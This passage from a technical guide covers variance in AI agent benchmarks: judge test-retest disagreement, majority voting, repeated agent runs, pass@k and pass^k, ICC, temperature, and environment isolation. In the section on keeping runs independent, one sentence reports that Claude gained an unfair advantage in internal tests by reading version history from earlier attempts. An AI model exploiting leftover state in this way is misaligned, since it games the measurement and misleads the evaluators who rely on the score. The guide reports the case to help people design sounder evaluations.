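The judge then scores only what no query can establish, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly or gave the customer correct advice. Programs also need checking against people, because native scoring in Im's study failed about a fifth of the episodes that people considered successful. Runs on which the program and the judge disagree are the most useful to read first. Reviewers should also read a smaller random sample of runs on which the two agree, because on WebArena both ranked the wrong agent higher.

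## Repeating the judge on fixed outputs

Evaluators can check a judge's consistency on every evaluation by running it again on the same outputs. This requires only more judge calls, whereas checking the judge against people requires labelled runs. The second pass shows how many verdicts change and how much uncertainty this adds to the score.

### How to run the test

The evaluator saves every trajectory exactly as the judge received it, including any shortened tool results, and does not run the agent again. The judge then scores the saved trajectories a second time with the same model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning budget and rule for extracting the verdict. Caching must be off. Ayyagari (2026) left caching on when rerunning four judges ten times each in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, and therefore treats the measured rates of change as lower bounds.

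Judge responses without a readable verdict should be counted separately. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of one judge's responses had no readable verdict, mostly because they reached the length limit first. Requiring the judge to fill in a fixed form with a verdict field removed nearly all of these failures.

The test measures the change in the average score and the test-retest disagreement. Suppose the judge regrades agent A's 200 trajectories and changes 6 verdicts, 4 to a pass and 2 to a fail. A's score moves from 62% to 63%, and the disagreement is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. The direction of the changes also matters, because random variation should turn about as many fails into passes as passes into fails. If 18 of 20 changed verdicts become passes, the provider may have altered the model.

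For pass-or-fail verdicts, the disagreement also gives C, the variance from judge calls in the earlier formula. If the judge passes a trajectory with probability q, one verdict has variance q(1 − q), and two independent calls differ with probability 2q(1 − q). The disagreement averaged over all trajectories is therefore twice C. The invented value of C, 0.016, corresponds to 3.2% disagreement, and this variance alone would give a score from 200 tasks a standard error of 0.9 points. With 20% disagreement, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

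Published "flip rates" are defined in different ways. Ayyagari's is the share of pairs of runs that differ, which is the test-retest disagreement. Others are the share of calls that differ from the majority verdict, which is a lower number. If 7 of 10 calls pass a trajectory and 3 fail it, 30% of calls differ from the majority, but 47% of pairs of calls differ from each other.

### GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts

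Yorke ran this test in October 2026 on 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark that compares models' answers in pairs. The answers came from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, which Yorke chose because their published comparison was close to even. The judge, a pinned version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, compared the two answers to each prompt twice, once in each order. Each time it chose one of five labels, ranging from one answer being significantly better to the other being significantly better. Yorke converted the labels to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative average as a loss, and zero as a tie.

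With Arena-Hard's default instructions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 in three runs on the same day, where 50 means the two models are even. On average, 21.2% of prompts (interval 18.4% to 24.1%) changed outcome between two such runs. Most of these prompts moved into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% went from a win for one model to a win for the other.

The changes were concentrated on close calls. Yorke used one run to measure how strongly the judge favoured either answer, and the other two to count changes:

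| Strength of preference (0 to 2) | Prompts that changed outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring rule. If the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly favours an answer in the other, the average is 0.5 and the prompt counts as a win. Counting such prompts as ties lowers the disagreement only to 19.3%.

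Even a one-point change in the average can alter a model's rank when other models have similar scores. Yorke compared each of the three runs with Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, and GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Several neighbouring models scored within about two points of it.

For uses that depend on single verdicts, such as training labels or lists of failed cases, the relevant figure is how often repeated verdicts disagree. One prompt in Yorke's earlier runs asked for a program and supplied three worked examples. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, yet in May the judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. An August repeat of the same setup reversed the verdict.

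### Why the changes cancel in the average

Between the first two October runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 in o3-mini's. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the split would often be less even than this. If all 105 prompts had moved the same way by one full step of the verdict scale (25 points on a single prompt), the score would have moved by more than 5 points. When the directions are random, the typical surplus on one side is only about √105, or 10 prompts, which moves the score by about half a point. The score actually moved by 1.2 points, partly because a prompt's score can change without its outcome changing.

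The number of changed verdicts grows in proportion to the number of prompts, but the typical surplus grows only with the square root of the number of prompts. With four times as many prompts, the average would vary half as much from run to run, while the share of changed verdicts would stay the same.

Ayyagari found the same pattern with ten candidate models, each compared with a fixed older model on Arena-Hard v0.1 and AlpacaEval 2. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about 5% of verdicts differed between two runs. But in all ten runs, the same models beat the older one, and the top one, top three and top five each contained the same models.

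Whether a ranking stays the same when the judge is rerun depends on the gaps between models as well as on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, but its top five included different models in at least 36% of pairs of runs because two models were almost exactly tied for fifth place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2% of its verdicts, and its top three differed in at least half of the pairs.

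A perfectly repeatable judge would not have made the rankings much more certain. Ayyagari estimated how many of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard each judge could not reliably separate. For Gemini, the estimate was six pairs when only the choice of prompts varied, and adding the judge's own variation did not change it. Across all the judges and both benchmarks, the judge's own variation added at most one pair.

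### Changing the instructions or the judge

Rerunning the judge with the same prompt also provides a baseline for evaluating a prompt change. If new instructions change 27% of verdicts, that is alarming when reruns alone change 2%, but unremarkable when they change 25%.

Yorke varied three parts of the instructions. The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a set that put accuracy first. The judge either reasoned before its verdict or returned only the label. And the prompt either included a sentence saying that the task was coding assistance or left it out. Together these make eight setups, each of which Yorke ran at least twice:

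| Setup | Average score | Outcomes changed by a rerun | Outcomes that differ from the default | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | 21.2% | | 18.5% |
| Coding description | 53.9 | 17.7% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 19.3% | 26.9% | 21.1% |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.1 | 19.3% | 28.2% | 19.3% |
| Label only | 49.4 | 5.6% | 41.6% | 43.5% |
| Label only, coding description | 49.9 | 7.0% | 37.7% | 41.0% |
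| Label only, accuracy first | 49.5 | 2.0% | 46.6% | 52.7% |
| Label only, accuracy first, coding description | 49.7 | 3.4% | 44.3% | 50.6% |

Yorke estimated the effect of the instructions by subtracting the average of the two setups' rerun disagreement from the disagreement between the setups. For the accuracy-first criteria, the effect was 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3)/2, or about 6.7 points, although the average score barely moved. For the coding description, it was 3.8 points, mainly from the mathematics prompts, for which the description was false. On the coding prompts, Yorke could not distinguish the description's effect from rerun disagreement.

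Asking for the label alone had a much larger effect, at 28.2 points. Rerunning this setup changed far fewer verdicts, but 31.4% of prompts became ties and only 4.0% switched winners. More ties pull the score towards 50, which may explain much of the four-point drop.

Yorke did not test why the label-only verdicts repeat so well. A likely reason is that the judge writes almost nothing before it decides, so rounding differences have fewer steps to build up over. Ayyagari also suggests this mechanism. The label-only prompt also dropped other instructions, such as writing a reference answer first and correcting mistakes, so the effect can't be attributed to the missing reasoning alone.

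Position bias may cause some of the new ties. If a judge slightly favours whichever answer comes first, it gives +1 in one order and −1 in the other, and the average is zero. Yorke's tie rate counts these ties together with those where the judge rated the answers equal. A judge with a consistent position bias would produce many ties and repeat them reliably, so the lower disagreement is not evidence that label-only judging is more accurate.

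Replacing the judge changed more outcomes than a rerun did. In May, Yorke ran two other judges once each with the default instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score differed from GPT-4.1's by only 0.18 points, but it gave a different outcome on 38.3% of prompts. That is 19.0 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 graded the same answers again in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a score 3.97 points lower than GPT-4.1's and a different outcome on 35.0% of prompts. GPT-4.1's kappa with itself, averaged over pairs of October runs, was 0.763, compared with 0.549 with Claude and 0.435 with Gemini. The judges also ran with different settings, including a reasoning budget of zero for Gemini, so these gaps are not due only to the change of model.

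A comparison that holds across reruns of one judge can also reverse under another. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should beat the other, based mostly on vendors' positioning or public leaderboards. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of these orderings held in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge. Only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above the open model Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher. This could be self-preference, but a length limit had cut off some of the answers, and the judges may have treated those differently.

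### Fifty votes on 29 questions

Two or three runs can show how often verdicts change overall, but not how the judge behaves on a particular item. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. The judges ran at temperature 1.0, the provider's default. The answers were deliberately close, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately.

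On average, 13.6% of votes differed from the majority. Two calls on the same comparison disagree more often, about 18% of the time, based on converting the published rate for each question. Yagubyan therefore understates the disagreement by describing the 13.6% as one comparison in seven changing on a rerun.

Dissent varied widely around the average. Of the 58 combinations of judge and question, 25 had no dissenting votes out of 50, while 16 had more than 20% dissent. The highest rate was on a reasoning question, where 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's votes differed from its most common verdict, a tie. More than half can differ because there are three possible verdicts. Coding, writing and reasoning questions tended to be the least stable.

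Yagubyan then drew smaller random samples from the 50 votes and checked how often each sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time and three votes about 90%. Reaching 95% took 11 votes.

These results are worse than the average flip rate suggests. If each vote had a 13.6% chance of dissenting on every item, the probability that at least two of three votes dissented would be 3 × 0.136² × 0.864 + 0.136³, or about 5%. A majority of three would then match the usual verdict 95% of the time, and a majority of eleven 99.8% of the time. But dissent varies between items, and extra votes help little when the judge is almost evenly split. With 44% dissent, one vote matches the usual verdict 56% of the time, three votes 59% and eleven votes 66%. Items with no dissent need only one vote. Applying the three-vote formula to each of Yagubyan's 58 combinations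 and averaging the results gives about 90%, as in the simulation.

The figure of 11 therefore applies to this set of questions and shouldn't be used as a general rule. Both of Yagubyan's judges came from the same provider, and the answers were closer in quality than those in most evaluations. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching even a 90% match took 15 votes.

Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers from call to call, which makes the flip rates harder to interpret. Suppose a judge always picks the answer shown first. In a fixed order, it would give 50 identical verdicts. In random order, its votes would split about 25 to 25 if they were counted by answer, so its choices would look random, but its flip rate would be zero if they were counted by position. Yagubyan uses the label "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, so it isn't clear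 which way the votes were counted for the flip rates.

At temperature zero, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. If votes were recorded by answer, this suggests that position had little effect, at least for GPT-4o-mini. If they were recorded by position, the judge picked the same position nearly every time. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by repeating the judge on each order separately. In Ayyagari's pilot test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the disagreement was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other.

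### Why some judges look much steadier

Other studies report much less variation, sometimes with the same judge model. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) repeated judgments three to five times at temperature zero, with caching off, on two sets of answer pairs. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Across the judges they ran repeatedly, alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4.1's alpha was 0.955 on MT-Bench and 0.891 on JudgeBench.

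Alpha is not the share of unchanged verdicts. With three possible verdicts, two random ones differ at most two-thirds of the time, so an alpha of 0.955 means that at most about 3% of verdicts changed (0.045 × 2/3). An alpha of 0.891 means at most about 7%. On that common scale, the studies compare as follows:

| Study | Judge | What it compared | Temperature | Verdicts that differ between two runs |
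|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ten models with an old baseline (Arena-Hard) | 0 | 0.13% |
| Norman and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Chatbot conversations | 0 | at most 3% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ten models with an old baseline (Arena-Hard) | 0 | 4.9% |
| Norman and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Harder pairs with correct answers | 0 | at most 7% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ten models with an old baseline (AlpacaEval 2) | 0 | 9.7% |
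| Yagubyan | Two small OpenAI models | Close pairs, random order | 1.0 | about 18% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1 | One close pair of models, both orders combined | 0 | 21.2% |

Part of the difference comes from how evenly matched the answers are. Yorke and Yagubyan both chose evenly matched answers. Ayyagari compared recent models with baselines from 2023, so more of the comparisons probably had a clear winner. Ayyagari's four judges differed mainly in how many items they changed their verdict on between runs. On those items, between 34% and 40% of pairs of runs disagreed for each judge. Verdicts on two nearly equal agents should therefore be less stable than a benchmark's published figure suggests, at least in pairwise judging.

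The rating scale also affects how often a judge agrees with itself. Each of Yorke's outcomes combines two calls on a five-label scale, so a small change in either call can switch a prompt between a tie and a win. A pass-or-fail judge makes one call with a single threshold. But it can also agree with itself because it barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, like the judge on tau2-bench that gave the same verdict on 98.2% of episodes while passing nearly all of them.

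Finally, some studies report the stability of averages or rankings instead of single verdicts. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of a response's scores grew from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1.0, but the correlation between the average scores and the responses' intended order was about 0.88 at every temperature. The responses were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels. *MÖVE*'s finding that scores varied more between judge models than between reruns is also about scores, and provides little evidence of how often a borderline verdict would change.

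High self-agreement can come from a bias. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues repeated, Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha on MT-Bench, at 0.992, and the strongest position bias, with a win rate for one position about 19 points from an even split.

### What a majority vote settles

If verdicts vary, an obvious remedy is to call the judge several times and take the majority. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested this with three open-weight judges that decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. Each judge ran three times with random sampling. They also ran each judge with sampling switched off, so that it always gave the same verdict. Balanced accuracy against human labels was as follows:

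| Judge | One sampled run (average) | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Majority voting was more accurate than a single sampled run for all three judges, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Switching sampling off made the judges perfectly repeatable but slightly less accurate. The gains from voting were much smaller than the gaps between the judges, so choosing a better judge would have helped far more.

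Voting helps only where the judge is usually right. As the number of calls grows, the majority settles on whichever verdict the judge gives more than half the time. Suppose the judge passes a certain failed run with probability 0.3. One call is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 22% of the time, and a majority of eleven is wrong 8% of the time. If the judge passes another failed run with probability 0.8, the corresponding error rates are 80%, 90% and 99%.

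In the invented example, the judge passes 26 of agent B's 90 failed runs. It might pass each failed run with a probability of 0.29, in which case a majority vote of eleven verdicts on each run would pass only about 6 of them. Or it might pass the same 26 runs every time, as the example assumed, and then voting would change nothing. Judging each run once can't distinguish the two cases, but judging them all again can, because about 41% of the verdicts on the failed runs would change in the first case and none in the second.

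A majority vote and an average of the same calls can therefore give different scores. If the judge passes each failed run with a probability of 0.29, averaging eleven calls still gives B about 26 false successes, with less random variation than a single call, while a majority vote gives it 6. With a probability of 0.6, averaging would give 54 and a majority of eleven about 68. Scores based on majority votes are not comparable with scores based on single calls, so anyone publishing a majority-vote score should state the voting rule.

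Evidence from essay grading suggests that consistent errors are common. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), nine of twelve judges were reliable with a single call per essay, and the other three needed two. But each judge was too harsh or too lenient in its own way, and changing the temperature hardly affected this. The best judge's error was smaller than the usual gap between two trained human raters on only one of four essay sets.

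## Repeating the agent on the same tasks

Calling the judge again on saved trajectories does not show what the agent would do on another attempt. Evaluators have to run the agent several times on each task to find that out. This costs much more than repeating the judge, but without it they cannot tell an agent that always solves the same 62% of tasks from one that has a 62% chance of solving each task.

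### How a small difference grows

When a language model answers a single question, a change in its wording often leaves the answer the same. An agent's wording also affects which tool it calls next, and the tool's result becomes part of the input for the following step. Small early differences between two runs can therefore soon give the agent different information to work from.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python web framework. The task was to let programs loop directly over the pages of Django's Paginator class. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file at a path it had assumed, then inserted the new code in the wrong place,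 which broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

One pair of runs can't prove that this choice of words decided the outcome, because the runs could also have diverged at many later points. Early differences like this are normal. With DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 at the model's usual temperature. At temperature zero, where rounding differences on the server can still change a token, the median pair diverged at token 56.

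*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which question-answering agents followed an average of 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs of the same task. Runs that diverge may still reach the same result, so the variation in a benchmark score depends on how often the outcome changes.

### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software. They tested three models with two scaffolds (the software that runs the model as an agent) and at two temperatures, one of them zero. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. Unit tests did the grading, so a judge's randomness played no part. The table shows the average score, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

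| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

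Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4%. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. A developer who runs the old and new versions of an agent once each could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement.

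These standard deviations measure the variation between repeated runs on the same 500 tasks. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so they are too small to use as the uncertainty of a score on new tasks. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, the standard error of a single run's score would be about 2.1 points across new sets of 500 tasks, compared with 1.5 across reruns on the same tasks.

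If a judge does the grading, its randomness adds to the agent's. In the invented example, agent A has a run variance R of 0.08 and a judge-call variance C of 0.016. If A ran again on its 200 tasks and the judge graded the new runs, 2 × (0.08 + 0.016), or about 19%, of the verdicts would change. That is about 38 tasks, not far below the 50 on which A and B differ. Regrading the old trajectories would change only 3.2% of the verdicts, so the remaining 16% is due to the agent.

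*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reports that the score's standard deviation over three complete reruns was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When only the judge was rerun, three times on fixed trajectories, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Kimi's scores appear to vary less over complete reruns than over repeated judging, even though complete reruns also include new judging. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so these figures show only that both kinds of variation were small on this benchmark.

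### Large swings on single tasks

A stable average can hide large changes on individual tasks, as it can with judges. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same GLM-5.1 agent five times. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 100. But of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. An agent can also pass all five runs of a task that it sometimes fails. If its chance of success on each run is 90%, it will pass all five 59% of the time.

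Scores can vary even more between runs on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) tests agents on office work in real business software, usually across several applications and more than 100 steps. The score for each task is the weighted share of checks that the final result passes. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model grades the open-ended outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three runs of a personnel task. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. A single run of each could have ranked either model higher. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times, so not every low score is due to chance.

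These cases are probably more extreme than most, because Shi and colleagues chose them to illustrate the problem. Across the whole benchmark, taking the best of three attempts instead of one raised the scores of four models by roughly 8 points.

Another of their cases shows how one early mistake can affect much of a score. Claude Opus 4.6 had to record invoices and a payment for a company, but it registered the customer under the name of the company's contact person. The agent attached all the later records to the wrong customer and reported success. The check for the customer's name was worth only 1 of the 33 points, but four later checks depended on it, so the agent lost 10 points in total. Another run could have kept those points by filling in the form correctly, without any more skill at bookkeeping.

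### One success, or success every time

Repeated runs make it possible to calculate three different scores. If an agent solved a task in c of N runs, the estimates are:

- pass@1 = c/N, the chance that a single attempt succeeds
- pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k)/(N choose k), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k = (c choose k)/(N choose k), the chance that all k attempts succeed

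Here "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs out of N. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of tau2-bench, introduced pass^k (read as "pass hat k") because an agent that serves customers has to succeed consistently.

Suppose an agent solved a task in 6 of 10 runs, so pass@1 is 60%. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. Four of these contain only failures, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%.

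Cubing the observed success rate (0.6³ = 21.6%) overestimates pass^3 on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this is equivalent to picking three runs with replacement, so the same success can be counted twice. The correct estimate is still very uncertain for a single task. If the true success rate is 60%, their formula gives pass^3 a standard error of about 18 points with ten runs. Averaging over many tasks makes the standard error much smaller.

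A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks. Applying the formulas to the average success rate instead gives a very different answer. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The actual figures are closer together because tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In five attempts, the agent would solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% some of the time and 47.1% never. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, solving 27.1% of the tasks only some of the time.

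Which score matters depends on how people will use the agent:

| Score | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | How often does a user who asks once get a working fix? |
| pass@5 | 52.9% | How often would five attempts include at least one working fix? |
| pass^5 | 15.5% | On how many tasks can users rely on success five times in a row? |

The 52.9% is useful only if someone can recognise the working fix among the five. Programmers with good tests often can, but if an agent books a customer's flight incorrectly, the customer doesn't benefit from four other attempts that would have gone well. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks when given one attempt, but solved only about 25% in every one of eight attempts.

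A lenient judge can inflate pass@k badly, because every extra attempt is another chance for a false pass. If the judge in the invented example had an independent 29% chance of passing each of agent B's failed runs, it would pass at least one of five failed attempts 82% of the time, and B would appear to solve most of the tasks it can never do.

The three scores can also show what kind of improvement an agent has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model is trained on the results of its own attempts. On a benchmark of business tasks, pass@1 rose in all five areas, most of all in banking support, where it went from 47.9% to 62.4%. But with five attempts per task, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it almost disappeared. Training probably made the model more reliable on tasks it could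 already solve occasionally, without adding many new ones. Customers who ask only once would notice this improvement, even though it barely changes pass@20.

### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is an established measure in psychology and medicine. For agents, it gives the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = T/(T + R)

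T and R are the task and run variances from the earlier formula. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, R is zero and the ICC is 1. If it has the same chance of success on every task, T is zero and so is the ICC. For agent A in the invented example, the ICC is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.08), or 0.64.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the ICC on two benchmarks, with 64 runs per question. GAIA has three levels of questions that require reasoning and tools, and FRAMES asks questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. An o4-mini judge compared each answer with a reference answer, so the run variance includes the judge's own. These are the results for two models with web search. The last column is calculated from the published ICCs and task variances:

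| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% |
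| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

The last column shows that outcomes on Level 3 differed between runs about twice as often for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-5 was less consistent, although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the Level 3 results that it is more consistent as well as more accurate. GPT-4o's outcomes rarely changed because it failed nearly every attempt. Its ICC was still low because its success rate also varied little from question to question. A low ICC can therefore mean either that an agent's results vary between runs or that its success rate is similar across tasks.

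The advice to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC also rises is therefore too strict. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of eight systems and the lowest ICC. Whether its lead is real depends on how large it is compared with its standard error. The evaluation used only 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that depends less on the mix of tasks. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails, 0 for one it passes half the time, and 0.04 for the task solved in 6 of 10 runs. Averaged over GAIA Level 3, it would be about 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for GPT-5. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested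 15 models on two benchmarks and found that overall reliability, which includes outcome consistency, had improved much less than accuracy.

Estimating the ICC requires repeated runs of every task. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per question on GAIA Levels 1 and 2, and after about 32 on Level 3. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64.

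Most of that fall comes from the method of calculation. With only a few runs per question, luck makes the questions' success rates look further apart than they are, and the method counts this as task variance. The usual correction subtracts R divided by the number of runs. With it, the same figures give 0.20 for two runs, 0.28 for eight and 0.30 for 64. About eight runs would therefore have been enough even on Level 3, although its 26 questions are too few to set a general rule.

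### Why not lower the temperature?

In the SWE-bench study, setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in agents' results. The standard deviation between runs stayed the same in two of the six combinations of model and scaffold and rose in the other four. With ten runs each, these rises could be due to chance.

Lowering the temperature also changes the system under test. DeepSWE-preview's score dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% with nano-agent, and from 34.4% to 19.2% with R2E-Gym. Users who run the model at its recommended temperature of 1.0 would learn little from the lower scores. Devstral-2's score hardly changed, but its usual temperature was already only 0.2. Evaluators can only tell whether a temperature change affects an agent's score by running the agent at both settings.

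Even if temperature zero made an agent perfectly repeatable, its score could be less precise. In Miller's true-or-false example, described earlier, temperature zero turns randomness in the answers into differences between questions, which repeated runs can't average away. In a second example, the chance of a correct answer at normal temperature is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the average score is 2/3. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets a question right if that chance is above one half and wrong otherwise. The average rises to 3/4, and the variance between questions increases about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. With one run per question, the total variance is slightly lower at temperature zero, 0.19 instead of 0.22. With many runs, it falls to nearly 0.04 at normal temperature but stays at 0.19 at temperature zero.

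The better approach is to run the agent at the temperature its users will have and to average several runs.

### Keeping the runs independent

Averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation only if the runs are independent. Anthropic's developer guide recommends starting every run in a clean environment, because leftover files and cached data can affect later runs. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. A booking agent has the same problem if the database still contains the reservation from its previous run.

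Shi and colleagues restored every application to a fixed starting state before each task and locked the software versions, settings and initial data. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, those also need to be cleared, unless the evaluation tests memory.

A reset doesn't protect against problems that affect many runs at once. If ten runs share a machine that runs out of memory, they may all fail for the same reason, and together they provide little more information than one run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of tasks in one setup failed because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which the agent's code ran. Most of these errors had nothing to do with the model's ability. In an evaluation with 200 tasks, 6% is 12 tasks, which is more than agent B's 10-task lead over A.

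Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six limits on computing resources. With the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the specified resources reduced this to 2.1%, with no clear change in the score, since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits reduced the errors to 0.5% and raised the score by 6 points compared with the strictest setting.

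Most of that gain came from methods the agent could use only with more memory, such as installing large software packages, rather than from fewer crashes. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a full set of data tools and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the calculation themselves and needed very little. The resource limits therefore affect what the benchmark measures, so both agents in a comparison need the same limits. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, five times the baseline amount raised the score by only 1.54 points.

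The log should record how each run ended, with separate labels for a finished attempt, a step limit, a timeout, a crash and a failed connection to the model. Before they see any scores, evaluators also need to decide which failures permit another attempt. A lost network connection is a good reason to repeat a run. Running out of memory is a less clear case, because the agent may have chosen a wasteful method that would also fail in normal use. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers. This is reasonable for predicting what users will experience, but it makes the agent's measured consistency depend partly on server reliability.

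Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the model's servers responded more slowly when busy, although it did not measure this formally. It recommends spreading runs over several times of day and on several days. Evaluators comparing two agents can also alternate between them, so that a slow afternoon affects both. If all of agent A's runs take place on Monday and all of agent B's on Tuesday, a server problem on one of those days looks like a difference between the agents, however many runs each had.

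## Putting an interval on a score and on a difference

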